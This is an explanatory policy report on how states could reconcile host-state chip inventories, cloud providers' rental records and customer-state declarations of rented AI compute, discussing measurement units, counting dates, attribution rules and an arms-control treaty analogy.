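# Reconciling host-state inventories, cloud rental records and customer-state declarations of AI compute

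## Why one rented chip appears in three records

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Analysts usually compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast network links. Many companies that train and run AI models own few or no chips and rent capacity through the cloud instead. The machines stay in the data center, and the customer sends work to them over a network.

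Governments that wanted to limit or monitor advanced AI together would probably have to tell one another how much AI compute, or computing capacity, they have. Counting a chip is easy when a company owns it and uses it in its home country. It is harder when the chip is in Malaysia, belongs to a Singaporean company and runs a Chinese company's models. Malaysia and China might both count it, or each might leave it for the other to count.

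A rented AI chip can appear in three records. The host state, where the data center is located, can draw up a host inventory of the AI chips in data centers on its territory. The provider, the company that rents out the capacity, keeps a rental record of which customer had how many chips, where and for how long. The customer state, to which the renting company belongs, can make a customer declaration of the total compute its companies rent abroad. Reconciliation means comparing the three records until they account for every rented chip. No agreement in force obliges states to exchange such declarations, so the evidence on how to reconcile the records comes from proposals, export controls and outside estimates of who rents what.

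### The parties to one chip

Malaysian officials could enter a building in Johor that houses a rented chip, count the servers, read serial numbers and compare the electricity bill with the equipment there. They could not tell from the machine who was using it. The rental contract may be between two foreign companies and does not have to pass through a Malaysian office.

The building often has a separate operator. Under colocation, the operator rents out space and power, and the tenant brings the chips. The operator knows who its tenant is and how much power the tenant draws, but it doesn't particularly need to know the tenant's customers, and outsiders may not learn who the tenant is. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the data center company DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites with links to Chinese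 tenants. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

Next comes the owner of the chip, who has the invoice and the serial number. The owner may also run the building, or may have nothing to do with it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and at one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital backs. That plan already involved a Malaysian site, a Singaporean tenant and an American investor, before any user of the chips came into it. (US authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which, as Business Standard reports, they suspect of helping to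 divert Nvidia chips to China.)

The provider is the company that rents out the computing capacity, whether or not it owns the chips or the building. It must assign machines to customers and bill for them, so its record is the only one of the three that links each machine to a customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal between the Chinese company Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. An inspector who counted all 15,000 would have the right number but would not learn that Tencent was the customer, which the provider knows from its contract.

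A cloud provider knows only the customer it bills. If a reseller rents capacity from the provider and rents it out again, the provider records the reseller's name, and only the reseller knows who the next customer is. For example, if a Singaporean reseller rents a chip to a Chinese firm, the provider records a Singaporean customer, while the Chinese firm reports to its own government that it rents the same chip. Both are correct. There may be more than one reseller between the provider and the final customer.

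The end user knows what it runs, what it pays and perhaps the region where its work runs, but it usually does not know which building the chip is in, let alone the chip's serial number. The user's government can demand the user's accounts and contracts, but it cannot count the chips in Johor.

The host inventory and the customer declaration have almost nothing in common to compare, so they have to be reconciled mainly through the rental records. An invented example with two host states and two customer states shows this.

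| Chips in | Chinese firms rent | Japanese firms rent | Home use or idle | Host inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 6,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Indonesia | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Customer declaration | 8,000 | 3,000 | | |

The host states know the totals at the right, and the customer states know those at the bottom. The providers' records contain the cells in the middle, which can't be worked out from the totals. For example, every total would be the same if Chinese firms had 3,000 chips in Malaysia and all 5,000 in Indonesia, and the Japanese firms' 3,000 were in Malaysia.

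If China declared 5,000 chips instead of 8,000, neither host inventory would change, because the host states counted machines and the machines are still there. The missing 3,000 would look like chips that are idle or in home use. Without the providers' records, the two sets of totals can establish only that all customer states together cannot rent more chips than all host states hold. In the example, the true declarations total 11,000 chips and the host states hold 15,000, which leaves room for considerable error or concealment.

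This is also why proposals to measure China's compute repeatedly focus on cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute without visibility into cloud providers' operations, and calls for a know-your-customer scheme that would require providers to identify their customers.

### What verification proposals ask states to declare

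Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on the chips in data centers and what they compute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses three example goals, which are locating AI compute, verifying that known compute is not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that evaluations of a model are authentic. To locate compute, a state reports its chips, and international inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. In a more technical approach, the chip would attest to its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, and the response times would indicate roughly where it is. This depends on a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

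They prefer to follow the chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, covert sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will allow many separate sites to act as one. Distributed training matters for rental too, because a company could rent a modest number of chips from each of several hosts.

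Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which is meant to rule out a large training run. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier tests the registry, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The data center then tries to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours (one chip for one hour) are too few for a violation.

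*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with the uses of AI chips instead of their locations. It covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months. Verifiers must check that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they need to know that the work of every known AI data center is accounted for, and that no one has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The evidence would come from six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

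The executive summary of Scher and Thiergart's report and the summary of Baker and colleagues' report both lack a rule for chips located in one state and rented by a company from another. Whether this is a defect depends on the agreement. If it bans all training runs above a certain size, it hardly matters whose run it is, and a registry for each data center may be enough. If it sets a ceiling for each state, or if states are only asked to publish their totals, the parties need to know which state a rented chip counts toward. A registry of workloads would not settle this, though it might be a natural place to add the customer's name.

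Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral agreement, but the Johor sites are in Malaysia. Unless Malaysia took part, or at least let inspectors in, there would be no host inventory for those sites, and the check would rely on the provider's record and China's own declaration. Scher and Thiergart observe that concentrating compute in few countries makes a regime easier, since fewer governments have to participate. Rental in third countries makes it harder by increasing that number.

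Much of this system has yet to be built. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections could begin at once if states granted access, but that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research first. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists building a fully verifiable data center and starting government research programs on AI verification as work still to be done. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute, which governments use when they have no declarations to read.

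The United States was in that position in 2026. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, listing the countries that host chips Chinese firms use remotely. The officials were still trying to identify the host states, a step that comes before counting the chips. A US rule of November 2026 makes some export licenses depend on who rents the chips, but it binds companies and creates no exchange of declarations between states.

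### How much compute the question concerns

Nearly all the published estimates are about Chinese firms. US export controls keep the most advanced chips from these firms, but renting the same chips was still legal under US law in May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. People in Washington therefore became interested in how much these firms rent.

That month, Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to sales data compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US AI laboratories use at cloud providers, including data centers that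 came online as late as May 2026, leaves about 11 million. She then sorts through a residual group of buyers that Epoch labels "Other" and arrives at roughly 9 million.

The 9 million are therefore all the chips that anyone could rent commercially. Chinese firms could hold them all only if every other customer in the world outside the leading US laboratories held none, so the figure is useful as an upper limit but not as an estimate. The lower bound is based on rentals reported by journalists or disclosed in company statements. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. It could be higher, since reporters do not find every contract, or lower, because reported leases fall through. Tencent was reportedly going to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but according to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled the deal at the start of November 2026 after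 officials in Washington expressed unease. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower, and King concludes that nobody knows the actual number. If providers track it, she writes, they do not share it publicly or, as far as she is aware, with the US government.

The Institute for Progress has made a narrower estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts remote access at 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100e in 2026 (about 22 percent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (about 32 percent). Business Standard, drawing on Nikkei Asia's account of the Institute's data, reports a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, which is close enough for rounded, third-hand figures.

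King's and the Institute's estimates of rented compute are fairly close, at 670,000 and 1 million H100e, but their totals for China are much further apart. King says renting boosts China's compute by over 60 percent. If that percentage goes with her lower bound, China had at most about 1.1 million H100e apart from the rented chips, whereas the Institute's figures imply 3.6 million. Some of the gap must come from the estimates' different dates, given how quickly companies are adding chips, and some may come from what was counted. The Institute included Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled ones. Rented compute is therefore about 38 percent of the total on King's numbers and 22 percent on the Institute's. ChinaTalk's estimate of this share also fell, from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, after it adopted a new model of China's compute. An error in counting the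 chips in China can thus change the estimated share of rented compute as much as an error in counting the rentals.

China is the best-documented customer state, but companies elsewhere also routinely use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. While those chips are in the United States, it is both the host state and the customer state. If one of these clouds ran an American developer's work on chips abroad, the United States would owe a customer declaration. The United States can also be the host state for a foreign customer. A Chinese firm may rent chips in Virginia as well as in Johor, and on ChinaTalk's reading, the US rule of November 2026 did not cover the Virginia case when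 BIS issued it.

King attributes about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI compute to the main cloud providers headquartered in the United States. Most of the rental records, which are the only link between machines and customers, would therefore come from companies under US jurisdiction. Other parties to an agreement would have to decide how far to rely on those records.

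## Choosing the unit and the date of the count

Officials can compare the three records only if the host state, the provider and the customer state count in the same way. Suppose a host state lists 10,000 chips in a data center on 30 June, and the customer state declares that its companies rented 3.6 million chip-hours there during June. Both may be describing a single lease of 10,000 chips that began on 16 June, but this is hard to see because one number is a count on one day and the other is a total for a month. Differences in the unit, or in what counts as having a chip, also make the records hard to compare.

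### Chips, H100-equivalents and TPP

The simplest unit is the chip. Inspectors can count chips in a building, and a rental contract usually gives their number and model. But AI chips differ greatly in speed, so a total that mixes models is hard to interpret. ChinaTalk estimates, from Epoch AI's data, that Chinese customers legally bought 116,423 of Nvidia's H800 chips and later 1,495,352 of its H20s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and the H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia designed after US rules became stricter. The H20s outnumber the H800s by almost 13 to 1 but have less than twice their combined computing speed.

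The conversion to H100e takes speed into account:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI in comparing chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation, and with fewer bits it calculates faster but less exactly. The ratio of the H20's speed to the H100's is about 0.15, so the 1,495,352 H20s come to 223,658 H100e. The H800's ratio is 1, and the newer B200's is about 2.5.

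A chip's peak speed is the rate at which it could calculate if it always had data to work on. When a chip runs a finished model (inference), it often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia's H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, meaning it reads its memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. If that is right, a customer state whose companies rent 100,000 H20s to run chatbots would declare only 15,000 H100e, although they could serve at least as many users as 100,000 H100s.

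Peak speed is also a manufacturer's specification. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether Chinese AI chips perform as well as their makers promise. Epoch AI used rated speed to find that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, and it adds a similar caution to that finding.

US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP):

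TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8-bit precision, its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. For chips that speed up in this way, TPP is H100e multiplied by 15,840, so it adds no information about memory. The two units diverge for a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but gains no speed at 8 bits. Epoch AI's method would count it as 0.5 H100e, but its TPP would equal the H100's because the US definition takes the highest value. Anyone who publishes a total in H100e therefore needs to give the precision.

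The US rule of November 2026 applies to companies from China and certain other countries with access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, 2026). At 15,840 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s, which agrees with the usual rough figure of 750. It is also about 300 B200s or 5,000 H20s, so an inspector who found 1,000 chips would have to know the model to tell whether they exceeded the threshold.

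States also have to decide which chips are powerful enough to list. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes US controls on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and on some with 1,600 or more. The H20's TPP is about 2,370. If an agreement adopted 4,800 as its minimum, declarations would omit all 1.5 million H20s.

One remedy is to report speed and memory bandwidth separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set separate limits on the two in January, when it agreed to consider some exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. States could declare the number of chips of each model and convert the counts using a shared table that lists both figures for each model. If they later disagreed about how much weight to give the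 H20, they could change the table without recounting the chips.

There is also pressure to stop using computing speed as the unit altogether. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes a shift to measuring computing power in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. Tokens are a poor unit for an inventory, though they are a reasonable measure of what customers buy from a chatbot company. A small model produces far more tokens than a large one on the same chip, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not know how many tokens its customers generate. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), a small Chinese outlet, daily token use in China rose 40 percent, from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to over 140 trillion in March 2026. China's official computing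 capacity rose 18 percent over the same months.

### Installed, reserved and used capacity

Officials who draw up a host inventory count installed capacity, meaning all the chips in the building, including any that are broken, waiting for a network connection or without a tenant. Available capacity is the working part that the provider can offer to customers. Usually only the provider and the building's operator know how large it is.

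Capacity is reserved when a customer has the right to use it and pays for it even if the chips sit idle. The provider can read reserved capacity from its bills and the customer from its contracts. Capacity is used when it runs the customer's work. The customer can find used capacity in its own logs, and the provider may be able to measure it. The host state can only estimate it roughly from the electricity bill.

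Installed, monitored and schedulable computing power can differ widely. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reports from a Chinese government conference that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops of computing power but schedule, or send work to, only 96,000. (A petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second.) CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts the schedulable part at 110,000 petaflops and the number of monitored facilities at 1,129. The official total for AI computing at the end of 2025 was 1,590,000 petaflops. If all these figures use the same numerical precision, the platform could monitor little more than half of the total and send work to 6 or 7 percent of it. The rest may still have been in use by its owners.

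China's industry ministry also publishes an occupancy rate, which was 71.4 percent in June 2026 (Xinhua, 2026). The rate measures how full the racks are in computing facilities of all kinds, so a rack of unused AI chips still counts as occupied. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, found that some AI data centers were much more heavily loaded than others.

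For rented chips, reserved capacity is the best basis for comparison, because the provider and the customer both know it and nobody else can use the chips while they are reserved. If customer states could declare used capacity instead, a company that reserved 10,000 chips and ran 6,000 of them would appear as 10,000 in the rental record and 6,000 in the declaration. Reserved capacity overstates the work done, but an agreement that limits training might still count it, since the customer could start using the other 4,000 chips at any time.

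### A fixed date or an average

A host inventory is a stock, the number of chips on a given day. Providers often bill by the hour, in which case their records measure a flow, the number of chip-hours billed over a period. That number includes hours when the customer runs nothing on the chip.

If a customer holds the same number of chips throughout a period, its chip-hours equal that number multiplied by the hours in the period. Rearranging gives

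average chips = chip-hours ÷ hours in the period

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 32.4 million chip-hours in that month averages 45,000 chips. A customer that held 90,000 chips for half the month and none for the other half would have the same average. In a 31-day month, which has 744 hours, the same chip-hours would average about 43,500 chips.

The difference between the two methods depends on the type of rental. The cases below are invented and refer to a 30-day month.

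| Case | Count on the last day | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips on a lease of several years | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 chips on a lease that starts on the 16th | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 12,000 chips on demand for five days, returned on the 20th | 0 rented | 2,000 |
| 3,000 chips that nobody rents | 3,000 installed, 0 rented | 0 rented |
| 1,000 chips that four customers share equally | 1,000, or 4,000 if each customer reports them all | 250 for each customer |

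The choice between a count and an average makes almost no difference for long leases, which include several of the largest reported Chinese rentals. It matters more for the lease that starts on the 16th. If the host state reports a count and the customer state reports an average, 5,000 chips seem to be missing even though both figures are correct.

A count on a fixed date is also easy to manipulate when chips are available on demand. A customer could return its chips the day before the count and rent them again the day after. This would hardly change its monthly average. However, a monthly average understates short bursts of use. The 12,000 chips in the table could carry out a sizable computation in five days but would count as only 2,000 in the monthly average.

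Nobody pays for the idle chips in the fourth case, so they generate no chip-hours and appear only in a count of installed chips. Shared chips, however, are harder to count on a fixed date. Several customers can take turns on a chip or each rent part of it, so each would have to be credited with a fraction of a chip. Chip-hours are easier to divide among customers, as long as the provider records each one's share.

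The time zone can also affect the count. If a lease of 45,000 chips begins at midnight in Malaysia on the first of the month, it begins at 16:00 on the last day of the previous month in coordinated universal time (UTC). A provider that keeps its books in UTC would assign 360,000 chip-hours to the previous month, which adds 500 chips to a 30-day average.

The provider knows when each lease began and ended, so it can calculate both the count and the average. Officials can compare the provider's count with the host state's inventory and its chip-hours with the customer state's declaration.

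### Converting China's official figure

China's official figure for the end of 2025 is 1,590 exaflops, or 1,590,000 petaflops. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the conversion is

1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The earliest known statement of the figure comes from a government press conference on 21 January 2026, recorded in China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026). Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said that China's "intelligent" computing power, the official term for AI computing, had reached 1,590 exaflops. Xie Cun, who heads a department at the ministry, said it exceeded 1,590 exaflops and mentioned it alongside 42 clusters of ten thousand chips. Neither official gave the numerical precision, explained which chips counted as intelligent, or said whether all of them were in operation.

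At 8-bit precision an H100 is twice as fast as at 16-bit, so the same total would be only 0.8 million H100e. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed about twice as high as 0.99 petaflops, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. If officials had added up these advertised speeds, the total would also be 0.8 million. At 32 bits, the H100's standard arithmetic units reach only about 0.067 petaflops, so the total would be nearly 24 million H100e. That is more than chipmakers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, so the 32-bit reading can safely be excluded.

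There is good evidence that the total is measured at 16-bit precision. The National Data Administration, a government agency, repeated the total in its annual report in June 2026 and gave the precision as 16-bit, according to Xinhua's summary in Huanqiu. The industry ministry then reported 2,185 exaflops at 16 bits for the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. This implies about 789 exaflops for June 2025, which closely matches the official 16-bit figure of 788 for that month given in Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*.

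The scope is less clear. MLex's *China urges breakthroughs in AI chip, computing power as government sharpens policy* (2026) attributes the 1,590 exaflops to China's domestic AI chips alone, perhaps because Zhang mentioned new Chinese chips immediately before giving the total. But Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) presents it as the capacity of the whole country, and Xie treated it as a measure of infrastructure. The National Bureau of Statistics notes in its annual communiqué that its data exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, but Zhang and Xie did not say whether the total covers them or whether it includes smuggled chips.

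The official total doubled between June and December 2025, although the market research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. The increase of about 800 exaflops equals roughly 810,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that all the Chinese-made chips it could count, over several years, provide about 904,000 H100e, so new installations are unlikely to account for the whole increase in six months. The government set up its national monitoring system in 2025, so officials may have begun to include data centers they had previously missed, though this is a guess. The December total of 1.6 million H100e is fairly close to the 1.8 million obtained by adding up ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China, but the scope is so uncertain that this does little to confirm either number.

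Comparisons with earlier years are even riskier. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's computing power at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, but that figure is for 32-bit precision and covers all kinds of computing. A reader comparing the two annual reports might conclude that capacity grew more than fivefold in a year. The journalist Gu reported that IDC's 2024 figure for AI computing alone was 725.3 exaflops.

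The exact date matters because capacity is growing quickly. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's total for the end of March, 292 exaflops more than three months earlier. At that rate, two accurate records dated a month apart would differ by almost 100,000 H100e.

Counts for the same date can also differ. Internet Info Agency quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as saying that the total was 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June 2026, 50.9 percent more than at the end of 2025. That increase implies a total of 1.59 million at the end of 2025, which matches the ministry's figure, so the institute and the ministry seem to agree about December. For June they differ by about 217,000 H100e at 16 bits. If the outlet quoted him correctly, officials of one government can disagree by about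 10 percent on a national total, even with no foreign customer or provider involved.

### A recommended reporting line

A workable declaration would have a separate line for each chip model and customer. Here is an invented example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Host state and chip model | Malaysia, Nvidia H20 |
| Installed at the end of 30 June, UTC | 20,000 chips |
| Reserved by customer A during June | 10.8 million chip-hours |
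| Average over 720 hours | 15,000 chips |
| H100e at 16-bit peak speed, without skipped zeros | 15,000 × 0.15 = 2,250 |

The host state would supply the number of installed chips, and the provider would supply the chip-hours and its own count of rented chips at the end of the month. The customer state would add up its companies' chip-hours for each host state and chip model. A shared table would list each model's peak speed and memory bandwidth. Reporting by model would not be new, since the US rule of November 2026 already requires some exporters to file monthly reports with the product name, total processing performance (TPP), quantity and transaction date. But the transaction date is a poor guide to when a chip starts work, and these reports could not replace an inventory.

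The strongest objection is that the monthly average hides short bursts of use. Providers could also report the largest number of chips that each customer held at any one time, but this would add another figure to verify. Companies may object that a breakdown by chip model reveals their plans to competitors. The table also depends on manufacturers' specifications, which may be unreliable, or incomplete for chips that a cloud company designs for its own use.

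Some customers could not fill in the line. A company that pays for an AI model by the token doesn't reserve any chips and usually doesn't know which type of chip runs it. The simplest solution would be to count those chips as the provider's own use, but a state's companies could then buy a great deal of computing abroad without any of it appearing in the customer declaration.

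## Choosing the rule that assigns a chip to a state

Suppose a company from state C owns an AI chip in a data center in state A and rents it to a company from state B. Location-based attribution assigns the chip to A, owner-based attribution assigns it to C, and user-based attribution assigns it to B. The choice should depend on what the parties to an agreement want to limit, because each state has a different kind of power over the chip. A can send inspectors into the building or cut off its electricity. C's company can sell the chip or move it to another country. B's company gets the results of its computations.

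Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, draw similar distinctions in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They look separately at the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Applying this scheme to nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market, they found that a country's position changes with the level of analysis. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which quotes the paper, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centers that are both on their territory and run by domestically owned cloud companies. In most other countries, then, the location and owner rules would assign these providers' chips to different states. The scheme has no level for the user, so it cannot by itself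 settle which state a rented chip should be assigned to.

### Three states under the three rules

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. State A hosts 100,000 chips. A's firms use 25,000 of them, B's use 45,000, C's use 20,000, and 10,000 are idle. State B hosts 200,000 chips, all used by B's firms. State C hosts 300,000 chips, of which C's firms use 270,000 and B's firms use 30,000. C's firms own 60,000 of the chips in A. Every other chip belongs to a firm from the state that hosts it.

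| | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| State B | 200,000 | 200,000 | 275,000 |
| State C | 300,000 | 360,000 | 290,000 |
| Idle | | | 10,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Counted by user, B has 275,000 chips, with 200,000 at home, 45,000 in A and 30,000 in C. Each column counts every chip once, so each adds up to 600,000, but a total that mixes the columns might not.

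If a treaty allowed each state 250,000 chips, C would exceed the limit by 50,000 chips when counted by location, 110,000 by owner and 40,000 by user. B would exceed it only by user. B's negotiators would therefore argue for location or ownership, and C's would prefer the user rule if they had to accept a limit at all. A is far below 250,000 under every rule, but it would exceed a limit of 80,000 by location, even though its own firms use only 25,000 chips.

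Firms could also get around each rule without anyone losing computing power. If the limit counts chips by location, C's firms could ship 50,000 chips to A and keep using them over the network. If it counts chips by owner, they could sell 110,000 chips to a leasing company in A and rent them back. If it counts chips by user, B's firms could rent 25,000 of their chips through a reseller in A, which would work if the officials counted the reseller as the user. The shipment would take time and leave customs records and an empty hall, while the sale and the reseller's contract would need only paperwork.

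### What each rule measures

Assigning each chip to the state where it is located suits an agreement that relies on inspections or on the power to shut down a site. The legal basis is the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that states with territorial jurisdiction over AI compute are better placed to impose rules on it than states without. A government can write laws for data centers abroad, but those laws are hard to enforce and other governments may contest them.

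The rule also needs the least evidence, because inspectors only have to count chips. Counting is harder for outsiders, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues found when they surveyed the cloud regions of six large providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of data centers in one area, and customers choose which region runs their work. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the Nvidia chips on their list. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and none were in China, so the higher count did not mean that China had more computing power.

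The survey did not show how many chips each region had. Providers treat these numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would give any. The results also went out of date quickly. In 2023 the six providers had only one region in Malaysia, and the only listed chip it offered was a model from 2017.

A location-based limit favors customer states over hosts. A state that has reached its limit at home can rent chips abroad, while the host uses up part of its own allowance on chips that serve foreign companies. A host such as Malaysia might reasonably refuse a ceiling on those terms. If the host stays out of the treaty, no ceiling covers the rented chips.

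Owner-based attribution shows which state's companies can sell the chips, move them or stop renting them out. It draws on the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The House of Lords Library relays an example about data, in which the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent.

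Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far the United States might reach through its companies. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 other countries and found that US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their investment value. The market research firm Synergy puts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If investment is proportional to capacity, the share that US law might reach is

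0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76 percent.

Richardson and colleagues call this a rough initial estimate. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, and they had little information on Chinese projects, which may be less likely to have US operators. The 76 percent includes every data center in the United States, whoever owns it, and operators abroad may not own the chips they run, so the figure does not measure ownership. The host states also have legal claims to the same foreign sites, and whether any claim amounts to control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

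In a count by owner, Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese share is a little over 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, and it excludes smuggled chips and all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding King's lower estimate of 670,000 rented H100e would raise it to about 8 percent. The two estimates are several months apart, so this shows only roughly how much the choice of rule matters.

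Officials can check ownership through invoices, import papers and company accounts, but companies can rearrange these records. An owner-based limit would favor states whose companies rent chips instead of buying them. The United States would bear the largest burden because it would have to declare chips that serve customers all over the world. It might take a different position if higher totals brought influence, such as more votes in the treaty's governing body, instead of restrictions.

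User-based attribution comes closest of the three to measuring what people usually worry about, a state's ability to train and run powerful AI. The user is the company whose work runs on the chip. People who talk to that company's chatbot do not count as users, even if millions of them live in another state. A cloud company that trains its own model on its own chips is both owner and user.

The nationality principle also applies when chips are assigned to the customer's state, because that state can order its companies to report what they rent abroad. But the evidence for this rule is the hardest to collect, because it comes from rental records and companies' reports to their own governments. The result also depends on the test used to decide a company's nationality. Host states and states with large cloud companies would favor this rule because chips rented to foreign customers would not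 count toward their totals.

Idle chips have no user. It is better to list them separately, as in the table, than to assign them to the owner, because a customer from any state might rent them the next day.

### Tanks, bank loans and tuna

States have faced similar problems with other things that cross borders. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set limits for two blocs of states on heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. In 1999, 30 states signed an adapted version that replaced this "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure" with limits for individual states (White House, 1999).

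OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) gives each state a national ceiling on the weapons it holds anywhere in the treaty area. A state with territory in the area also has a territorial ceiling on tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery. The territorial ceiling covers the state's own weapons on its territory and any foreign ones it allows in. An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the US national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. This was not double counting, because the national and territorial totals did not have to be added together.

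Germany's national ceiling was 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling was 4,704, which left room for at least 1,260 foreign tanks. Luxembourg had no tanks of its own but could host 143. The United States could have 1,812 tanks in the area but had no territorial ceiling because it had no territory there. Both of Poland's ceilings were 1,730, so it could host foreign tanks on a lasting basis only if it kept fewer than that of its own at home.

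The agreement calls the gap between a state's own holdings on its territory and its territorial ceiling "headroom". A host had to notify the other parties how much headroom it had authorized another state to use, from when, and for how long. For example, if state A accepted a territorial ceiling of 100,000 chips and its own firms used 25,000, it would have headroom of 75,000. It could authorize 45,000 for B and 20,000 for C, with 10,000 left over. Foreign weapons could normally enter a state only with its explicit consent, but foreign companies can now rent chips in most places without asking the host government, so A would need a licensing system.

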